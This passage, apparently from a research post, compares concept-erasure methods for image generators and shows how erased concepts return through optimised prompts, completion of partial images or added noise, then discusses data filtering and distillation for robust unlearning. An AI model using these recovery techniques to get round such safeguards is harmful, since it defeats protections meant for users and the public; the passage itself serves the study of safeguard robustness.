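UCE and ESD-x, which edit the connections between the prompt and the image, mostly steer the model away from a concept. They appear to work on ordinary prompts, but the concept returns when someone searches for a better input or lets the edited model finish an image that the original model began. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make images of the concept less likely, comes closest to destroying the concept, but it damages unrelated concepts much more. STEREO resists optimised inputs but is weaker when finishing partial images, so relying on one kind of test can be misleading.

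Adding random noise while the model generates an image can also bring a concept back, because it lets the model produce images it otherwise wouldn't. The researchers kept the best of several attempts, which raises these figures. None of these tests changed the model's weights, so the concept might still return after fine-tuning even if an erasure method passed them all.

A safer approach may be to start with weights that never contained the unwanted knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters the data before pre-training and reports that the resulting safeguards resist tampering. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with an unlearned model and trains a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate its outputs. The new network doesn't reuse the old hidden layers, so it can learn the unwanted knowledge only from what the outputs still reveal. The paper compares how this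 network and a model trained on filtered data relearn the knowledge, and finds that distillation makes unlearning more robust.

Neither approach transfers easily to a property such as gender. Hints of gender occur in so much ordinary text that filtering them out would remove much of what a language model needs to learn. Later fine-tuning on biographies could also teach the model gender from scratch.
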